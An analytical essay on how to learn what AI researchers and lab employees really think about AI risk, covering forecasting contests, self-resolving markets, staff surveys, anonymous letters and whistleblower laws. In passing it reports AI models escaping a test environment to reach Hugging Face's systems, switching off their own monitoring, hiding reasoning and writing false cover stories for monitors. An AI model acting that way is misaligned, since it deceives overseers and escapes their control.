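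Splitting the question this way may also make it easier to answer candidly, as may asking for the risk under different policies. A safety researcher, for example, can admit that slow progress would be fairly safe without seeming to abandon her cause. The Institute did not test whether people answered differently for this reason.

Some of the panel's questions will resolve soon, which gives participants a reason to protect their track records. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the wave closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the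 models, so a forecaster who correctly expected governments to become alarmed would not yet have earned credit for it.

In another wave, the Institute asked when AGI would arrive. People disagree about what would count, so the question resolves according to whether most of the panel later agrees that AGI exists. This avoids years of argument over a definition, but it means participants are forecasting when the panel will agree. An expert who believes that AGI will arrive in 2035, and that her colleagues will take another five years to admit it, should answer 2040. A reader could mistake that for the year she expects AGI to arrive. Personal stakes may also affect the panel's judgment, since people who forecast a late date might be reluctant to concede that AGI exists, and people whose companies claim to have built it might be eager to agree.

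### Contests that reward only the winners

Public forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open let people forecast under pseudonyms, so an AI researcher can post an estimate without telling her employer. But a pseudonym can acquire its own reputation, and its owner may distort her forecasts to improve that reputation.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how a prize for the best score can reward dishonesty even when the scoring formula rewards honesty. The paper's example also works for an AI accident. Suppose one forecaster thinks a serious accident next year is 20 percent likely, and her only rival reports 10 percent. If she reports 20 percent, she will have the better score only if the accident happens, so by her own estimate she has a 20 percent chance of winning. If she understates the risk and reports 5 percent,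 she will win if there is no accident, which she considers 80 percent likely.

In a large contest she might exaggerate in the other direction. Suppose ten of her hundred rivals have said zero and others have said as much as 50 percent. An honest 20 percent cannot win, because somebody else will be closer whatever happens. Saying zero would at best let her share the prize with ten others, but saying 90 percent would win it for her alone if the accident happened. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, told an interviewer that he had modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

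Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without some randomness can always make honesty the only best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on how her score compares with the average of her rivals' scores. In the example, the worried forecaster would have a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she honestly reported 20 percent, and a 49.4 percent chance if she reported 5 percent. Honesty improves her chances, but the winner is chosen almost at random. To reward skill more reliably, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each of many questions and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. That keeps forecasters honest only if they think the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others, which is rarely true of questions about AI, because a sudden leap in capabilities would change the answers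 to dozens of them at once.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found similar problems on real websites as they then worked. Metaculus's prize tournaments encouraged exaggeration because only the top few places won money. Its general leaderboard instead rewarded people for forecasting on as many questions as possible. One of the pair, himself among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median on every question. They also showed that Good Judgment Open's scoring formula could reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, even when those beliefs were correct. Good Judgment also recruited superforecasters from the top 2 percent of the site's users, which gave people a further reason to take risks for a high rank.

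Contests can also discourage people from explaining their forecasts. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize fund, so few people took part in the first round that the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. But a good comment helps rivals, and one of the site's top ten forecasters said he had commented less over time because he realised it was better for him not to share. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn what insiders know, because a probability alone reveals much less than the reasons for it.

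### Markets that settle on a later opinion

In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen and collect any winnings once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can settle without anyone knowing the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see the earlier estimates, and add their own. After each estimate, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5 percent, about 20 people will take part on average. The organiser then treats the final estimate as the truth and pays earlier participants according to how much closer they moved the market to it.

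Suppose the previous participant put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, a researcher raises it to 10, and the market closes at 12. Her payment is:

0.12 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) + 0.88 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = 0.036

If the market had closed at 4 percent, she would have lost 0.024 under the same formula. If she had repeated the previous estimate, she would have earned nothing. This deals with one weakness of peer prediction, because participants cannot make money by all giving the same uninformative answer.

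A participant has a reason to be honest because the last participant will have seen her estimate and everyone else's. If she trusts the others, she should expect the final figure to match her current belief on average. If she thought it would be higher, she would already have a reason to raise her own estimate. The last few participants might try to mislead the person who settles the market, so they receive a flat fee instead.

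Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if participants are fully rational, start from shared beliefs and have independent evidence. AI researchers read many of the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so their evidence overlaps. A worried researcher who expects later participants to be dismissive will earn more by keeping her estimate low, as she would under reciprocal scoring, and a sceptic who expects alarmists to follow her will earn more by raising hers.

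The flat fee also gives someone who wants to influence policy a chance to lie without losing money. If the market has a 5 percent chance of closing after each estimate and the last five people get the flat fee, any participant has about a 23 percent chance of being one of them. A false estimate would then cost her nothing, and if she were the last, it would become the published result. She cannot know in advance whether she will get the flat fee, so she still risks losing money by lying, but a prize of a few dollars would be too small to deter someone who cared about the outcome of a vote on AI regulation.

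## Staff surveys and anonymous signatures at AI companies

The people who know most about an unreleased AI model usually work for the company that built it, and surveys of published researchers miss many of them. For anyone to trust a survey of these employees, its organiser has to show that the respondents really work there. But the usual proofs of employment, such as a staff badge or a work email address, also reveal who the respondents are. A company that surveys its own staff already knows who works for it, but employees may worry that it will find out who said what.

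### Why an unverified survey proves little

In October 2026, the marketing agency Movchan published a survey of "AI workers". *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 percent of respondents had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

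These numbers mean little unless readers know how the agency found its respondents and checked where they worked. People who take online surveys for money sometimes claim whatever job will qualify them. If three-quarters of the respondents were impostors and 95 percent of the impostors answered "yes", the share among real AI workers would be 43 percent. If a quarter were impostors and 40 percent of them answered "yes", it would be 96 percent. The label "AI worker" is also vague, since it could cover both someone who tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities and someone concerned about a shop's chatbot giving the wrong refund policy. Silence may be common, as the survey suggests, but the survey cannot establish how common it is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

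### Checking employment without learning names

The simplest way to check that participants work at the company is to send each person a link at her work email address. This keeps out most outsiders, but it gives the organiser a list of names and may let the employer see who received the message. IPTF, a privacy project hosted by the Ethereum blockchain community, describes the same weakness in online petitions, which generally keep signers in a central database tied to email accounts. The European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU petition, requires signers in 18 of the 27 member states to give a government authority their passport or national identity number. That makes fraud difficult, but signers have to trust the authority with their names.

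A safer arrangement divides the work between two organisations. A law firm, for example, could check each researcher's badge and let her draw a sealed envelope containing a one-use code. She would then enter the code on a survey site run by the other organisation. The firm would know that she had drawn a code but not which one, and the survey operator would know the code but not her name. Even if the two compared their files, they could not match her to her answers unless the firm had secretly marked the envelopes.

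In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum worked out how to do without that trust. In a paper version of his *blind signature*, the researcher writes a random number on a slip and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The firm checks her badge and signs the outside of the envelope, which copies the signature onto the slip. She takes the slip out and later sends it in with her answers. The organiser can see that the firm approved the slip, but the firm has never seen the number on it. Software can do the same with mathematics instead of carbon paper. However, if only she asks for a signature that week and one set of answers arrives the next day, anybody can guess whose it is.

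### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, opened a survey in 2026 for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to AIWI, the questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which disclosure channels exist. The survey is not designed to produce a probability of catastrophe. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions, though this approval doesn't show that participants are who they claim to be.

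AIWI combines several checks on its respondents. It recruits them through "verified entry points", which give it a first indication of who they are and where they work. It asks trivial questions about the industry that only people inside these companies should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire, and plans to remove contradictory answers that suggest bad faith.

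The insider questions work less well when outsiders make up more of the people filling in the form. Suppose 95 percent of employees pass them and 10 percent of outsiders do. If 100 of each fill in the form, 95 employees and 10 outsiders get through, so about a tenth of the accepted responses come from outsiders. If 40 employees and 400 outsiders fill it in, 38 employees and 40 outsiders get through, so just over half come from outsiders. Former employees and employees' friends may also know the answers, while new employees may not.

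Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. But if AIWI circulates a special link among employees of one company, anyone who uses it reveals her employer even if she leaves that question blank. If a contact forwards the link to a group chat of eight people, that narrows the possible respondents to those eight.

AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but it also says that it will monitor metadata on survey completion. It may mean that it records how long people take and which pages they visit, but not their internet addresses. Even so, the two statements conflict as written, and completion times can help identify respondents. If an employer's network log shows that one employee visited the site at 2:07 p.m., and a completed survey has the same time, anyone with both records can link the survey to that employee. AIWI reduces this risk by telling people to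 use a personal device and a private network.

Respondents can also book an interview, and AIWI suggests they use an email alias to conceal their identity. Its suggestions include Apple's service, which generates a random address, and adding "+survey" to a Gmail username, which still reveals the respondent's usual address to AIWI.

AIWI tries to remove one motive for dishonesty by promising not to rank companies, so that respondents can't help or hurt their employers with their answers. Respondents might still exaggerate their difficulties because they want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, which AIWI campaigns for, or play them down because they oppose regulation. People with a grievance may also be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a whistleblowing group's questionnaire. AIWI has said it will publish a report, but no findings appear to be public yet.

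### One person in a group of twenty

A survey can identify people without asking for their names. Suppose 20 people at a company test its models for dangerous abilities, and the survey asks for their team, their office and whether they are senior. A manager who knows these details from memory could use them to work out who gave some of the responses.

| Team | Office | Junior staff | Senior staff |
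|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | San Francisco | 4 | 2 |
| Biology | London | 1 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | San Francisco | 6 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | London | 2 | 1 |

No single answer about field, seniority or location identifies any of the 20 people. Eight work on biology, seven are senior and five are in London. But only three of the biologists are senior, and only one of those three is in London. If she writes that the next model could be catastrophic, the manager will know who wrote it. Two of her colleagues also have unique combinations of answers, so the three questions together identify three of the 20.

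If the organiser drops the question about offices, the smallest group is the three senior biologists. That helps protect their anonymity unless all three give the same answer. If the organiser reports that every senior biologist is worried, the manager learns what each of them thinks without having to match answers to people. An organiser can combine small groups before publishing, but anyone with the raw answers can still see the details.

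Repeating a survey can also reveal how one person answered. Suppose that six of the 20 say in March that they are worried. One person resigns, and in April five of the remaining 19 say they are worried. Unless somebody changed their mind, the person who left was one of the six.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its staff to help decide whether its models are dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Its safety policy set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

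Anthropic had relied on automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold of completely automating a junior machine-learning researcher, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored too high for the tests to rule this out. According to Anthropic, 18 technical staff, mostly from among the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic then asked them directly whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. Two described it as a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold.

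Anthropic decided in advance that it would count the survey as reassuring only if fewer than half of the 18 participants believed Claude could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of how much it multiplied their productivity was below three. Setting the rule first made it harder to dismiss a worrying result, but the rule was lenient, because Anthropic could still have counted the survey as reassuring if eight participants had said Claude could replace a junior researcher.

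The survey mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, because most of the automated tests had become too easy for that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company's decision rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff. This time, Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users. It asked whether, with better tools and supporting software, the model had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic set no threshold in advance.

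Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the five who didn't say it was unlikely had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

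Anthropic knew which five people to contact, so the answers were not anonymous. It was reasonable to ask them what they had meant, since the question was complicated and some of their answers conflicted. But Anthropic described no similar check of the eleven reassuring answers. If a fifth of each group had misunderstood the question, questioning only the five would correct about one mistake and leave about two among the eleven. Any correction to the five answers could only lower the number of people who thought the model was close to replacing a researcher.

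Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. Fifteen had said the chance was below 50 percent, some only after the follow-up. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

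METR objected more strongly to the answer options. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 45 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model would meet the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent" or letting people enter any figure.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards at issue, and its opening described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the title and opening a minor problem, and thought it was fair to tell people what the survey was for.

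A sample of 16 is also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had sincerely said no, as many as 17 percent of its technical staff might have said yes. Survey results also depend on who takes part. The average estimate of how much Claude improved productivity fell from 220 percent for Opus 4.5 to 152 percent for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was generally better. Anthropic noted that its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users.

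METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on its own tests and months of public use, and thought Anthropic's survey provided little evidence. It also doubted that even candid staff could judge such things accurately, given its experience with studies of programmers' productivity. METR's review was not completely independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication, though Anthropic allowed it to appear without redactions.

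Anthropic has continued to survey its staff. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, has a section on internal survey results.

### When an answer could delay a product

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but saw a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey, according to the blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*. One answer can matter far more among 16 respondents than among the thousands in a survey of the whole field. An employee who insisted that the model could replace a researcher might delay a launch that her colleagues had worked on for months, and Anthropic would know that she was responsible.

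This could bias the answers in either direction. Equity and loyalty give employees a reason to say that the model is not ready to replace anyone. But saying that it is ready praises the product, so an employee who is proud of her work might exaggerate its abilities. An employee who wants AI development to slow down might also say that the model is ready, in the hope of causing a delay.

In this case, a yes would probably have required little more of Anthropic. It already had the security required for AI R&D-4. It had also promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard required at that threshold, for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 a few days after the launch. Anthropic had adopted this policy to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgments about what a model could do. The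 policy also gives employees less reason to shade their answers, since the company will take the same precautions whatever they say.

A company could measure the pressure on its technical staff directly by randomly assigning half to answer on a named internal form and half through an outside organisation with one-use codes. If 15 percent said yes to a question on the named form and 30 percent said yes in private, about 120 people in each half would give the company an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic has far more than 240 employees, but has so far consulted fewer than 20 at a time.

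### Anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A copy of the public list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 (about 24 percent) anonymous. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total later passed 1,300, according to Fortune (2026).

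Each anonymous entry on the copied list still shows an employer, as in "Anonymous — Meta", but not how the organisers confirmed it. If they used work email addresses, they know who these people are, and the signatures are confidential rather than anonymous. Listing only an employer conceals a person's identity well at a company with thousands of staff but poorly at a small one, and only 18 signatories came from outside the four biggest contributors. Named signatures further reduce the number of people who could have signed anonymously. If 17 people in a team of 20 sign by name, a colleague who suspects that someone else on the team signed anonymously has only three people to consider.

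The most frightened employees would not have signed at all, so the 24 percent can't be read as the share who were afraid. Suppose 100 people at each of two companies agree with a letter. At the first, 60 sign by name, 20 sign anonymously and 20 are too afraid to sign. At the second, 30 sign by name, 10 sign anonymously and 60 are too afraid to sign. A quarter of the signatures are anonymous at both companies, although fear kept 40 people from giving their names at the first and 70 at the second. Some people also withhold their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as wanting to avoid journalists or online abuse.

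Anonymity was more common on two earlier letters. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The other letter, from Google and OpenAI employees, supported Anthropic in a dispute with the American defence secretary. Engadget reported that about half of its more than 450 signatories were anonymous. Its organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, had verified that every signatory was a current employee.

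The lower anonymous share on "Pacing the Frontier" may reflect the companies' own support for the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work the letter called for, in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. An employee takes little risk by signing something her employer has endorsed. But the three letters made different requests of different people, and the 2024 letter had only 13 signatories, so a single person's choice to sign anonymously changes its share by about eight percentage points. A fairer test would check whether, on the same letter, fewer people hid their names at companies whose chief executive had signed.

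Endorsement also makes it more awkward not to sign. An Anthropic employee who thought the letter was a mistake could see that her chief executive and more than 500 colleagues disagreed with her, and they could see that her name was missing. Some people may have signed to fit in. Neither the letter nor the Center for AI Safety's statement shows how many people disagreed with it.

A signature also doesn't show how worried someone is, because people with very different estimates of the risk could all want governments to be able to slow AI down. Jacob Coxon signed by name in July, but went much further than the letter when he resigned from Anthropic in September.

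## Confidential reporting channels and anonymous press sources

In a report to a manager, a regulator or a journalist, a researcher can describe specific events she has seen, whereas survey answers and signed statements usually convey only her opinions. For example, she might report that a model switched off its own monitoring during a test on a certain day, and somebody could then check the logs to see whether she is right.

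However, reports come only from people who decide to make them. Suppose 30 employees saw that test and one reported it. The other 29 may have thought the result was harmless, been afraid to speak, or assumed that a colleague had already reported it. An investigator can find out what the model did and still not know how many of the 30 were worried.

### How aviation collects reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning TWA's.

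The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme the next year. Many pilots distrusted it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which could do neither, took over as a neutral operator. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding ever since. The system has received more than two million reports.

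A pilot, controller or mechanic who reports to ASRS gives her name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can phone her if something is unclear. They then send the strip back to her and remove details that could identify her before they add the report to a public database. Her report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA without naming her. However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

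The FAA also rewards reporting with limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not apply if the pilot committed a crime, had an accident, or broke another rule in the previous five years.

NASA warns users of the database not to treat the number of reports as a rate. Suppose pilots make 100 altitude errors a month and report 10 percent of them. After a publicity campaign, they make only 60 errors but report 30 percent, so reports rise from 10 to 18 even though flying has become safer. The count shows only that at least 18 errors occurred, if analysts have merged reports of the same event.

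AI companies would find parts of this system hard to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach to the same airport, so a report without a name, date or flight number can still be useful. But if only eight people test an unreleased model, an analyst who removes everything that could identify one of them may have to remove the model, the test and the result.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not stop a "covered employee" from warning certain officials or her superiors about a catastrophic risk, or punish her for doing so, even if the company has broken no law. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger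 exists.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

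The law defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A court may have to decide. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is also unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

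Other employees are protected when they report violations of law, and SB 53 created several new requirements that a developer can violate. A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If it earns more than $500 million a year, it must also follow its own published safety framework. No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. As written, that ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as concealing it, so it gives employees a protected way to report their employer's dishonest public statements about risk.

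Developers above the $500 million threshold must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds.

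Anonymity matters here because an employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the new protection against retaliation also requires reasonable cause. If she reports a sincere hunch and her manager works out who she is, she may have no claim under that part of the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. An employee who does have a claim can also sue for damages. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

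California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year from 2027, so there is no official count for 2026. The summaries will include only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, which leaves out those made to a supervisor or through the company's own channel.

### Europe's tool and the companies' own policies

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act without giving their names, and the Office can reply through a secure inbox. The EU's general protections for whistleblowers have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These protections also cover contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members, which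 matters because couples often both work in AI. The Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received.

Company policies have changed since 2024, when OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and later that year it published a policy on raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of that policy.

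A company channel is quick, and the people who receive a report already understand the model. But the company is investigating itself, so the channel lacks the neutral operator that made pilots willing to use ASRS. Neither company appears to publish regular counts of the safety reports it receives. Such counts would also be hard to interpret, because a company with few reports might have safe models, frightened staff, or managers who fix problems before anyone files a report.

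### The proposed American law

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security gap that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people at the company with authority to act.

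Under the bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back and twice the pay she had lost, and no contract could waive her rights. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in their analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. Suppose a dismissed researcher loses $300,000 in salary and $1 million in unvested shares over a year. Double back pay would give her $600,000, but if the court ignored the shares, she would still be $700,000 worse off than if she had kept quiet.

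Twenty-two groups have endorsed the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

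Congress could also weaken existing protections. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) described a separate proposal that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

| | SB 53 | EU tool | Company channels | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Open | Differ by company | Pending |
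| Who has protection | Employees, but only covered ones for dangers that break no law | Workers, including contractors | Depends on the policy and local law | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of company policy and other concerns | Violations of federal law, security gaps and neglected dangers |
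| Anonymous route | Yes, inside large developers | Yes | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic | None required |
| Published count of reports | First summary due in 2027 | None apparent | None apparent | Not yet law |

### When a researcher thinks a model is too dangerous

Most of these channels are for reporting violations or incidents, not for opinions such as "this model is too dangerous." The EU tool would accept a researcher's report of that opinion only as evidence of a breach, for instance that the developer had not properly assessed the model's risks. Anthropic's 2024 channel likewise dealt with breaches of the company's policy. SB 53 and the American bill also protect some warnings about dangers that break no law.

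Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one did in July 2026. For SB 53 to protect her, she would have had to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI failure is hard to calculate. New York's whistleblower law covers reports of serious danger to even one person.

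The incident itself might not have been reportable under SB 53 either. If a model escapes but hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, the escape generally counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the same definition applies.

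The American bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it covers warnings like this one more readily. LawAI considers its most important feature to be the protection of people who report dangers that break no law. But Gitau and colleagues would delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that her employer had handled it badly, and the employer could cite any response at all as a defence. They also want to protect outside evaluators, who may test a model before its release under a partnership without being the developer's employees or contractors.

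Both laws require a danger to be specific. An employee who has watched a model help design a pathogen can probably meet that requirement, but one who thinks AI in general has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody within a decade probably cannot, however sincere she is, because she has not connected the danger to anything her employer is doing. SB 53 also requires the risk to be "material" but sets no probability threshold, so a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent cannot be sure she qualifies.

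The channels are also little use to sceptics. A researcher at a safety non-profit who believes her colleagues are exaggerating has no danger to report, and usually no legal violation. A sceptic at an AI company could report a misleading public statement under SB 53, but not a colleague's inflated private estimate. Even a perfect whistleblower system would therefore collect more reports from researchers who hide their alarm than from those who hide their doubts.

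### Private chats and unnamed sources

A researcher can also go to a journalist, who will listen to an opinion that fits no legal definition, but neither SB 53 nor the American bill protects her for doing so. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosures when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. EU law already protects public disclosures in some similar circumstances.

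In a September 2026 New York Times report reprinted by The Irish Times, a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described discussions in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. The reporters gave the number of sources for several claims. Nine said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face attack to decide what to do. Six said workers were urging executives to pause development. Two had attended a meeting at which Sam Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

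These counts help separate well-supported claims from thinly supported ones, but they don't measure how common a view is among employees. A reporter who asks about private chats on AI safety will mostly find people who take part in them, and a colleague who thought the discussion was overwrought would probably have left or never joined. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the groups they were in, which suggests that the same people may have been in many of the chats.

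Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to them, models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

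The companies' replies were partly conciliatory. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. These replies support the idea that the companies see a problem, but they do not show what share of the staff consider the models too dangerous to release.

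Mills's two dozen sources, though many for a news story, are very few for a survey. In July, 863 employees of the two companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Even 25 sources from those companies would equal only 3 percent of that number, and some of her sources were outside them. A source who says that "many" colleagues agree with her is also predicting her peers' answers, and she may be as wrong as the natural language processing researchers who overestimated their field's belief in scaling.

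Selection can make a story like this overstate or understate employees' concern, and readers cannot tell which. An employee who thinks the new model is fine has no scoop, so she is less likely to contact a reporter or be quoted. But the employees with the most to lose may refuse to talk, and they could include those who have seen the most alarming results.

Readers also cannot judge an unnamed source's motives. She may want to stop a release, embarrass a manager, or raise the value of her shares. A reporter who knows her name can ask about these motives and check that she works at the company, which the organiser of an unverified online survey cannot do. But readers have to trust the reporter's judgment.

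### Testimony under people's own names

Readers can learn much more about a named source than about an anonymous one. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly in September that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all", through near-term or long-term risks or both. Anybody can look up what they work on, compare what they say now with what they said earlier, and ask them to explain. They risk their reputations if they exaggerate.

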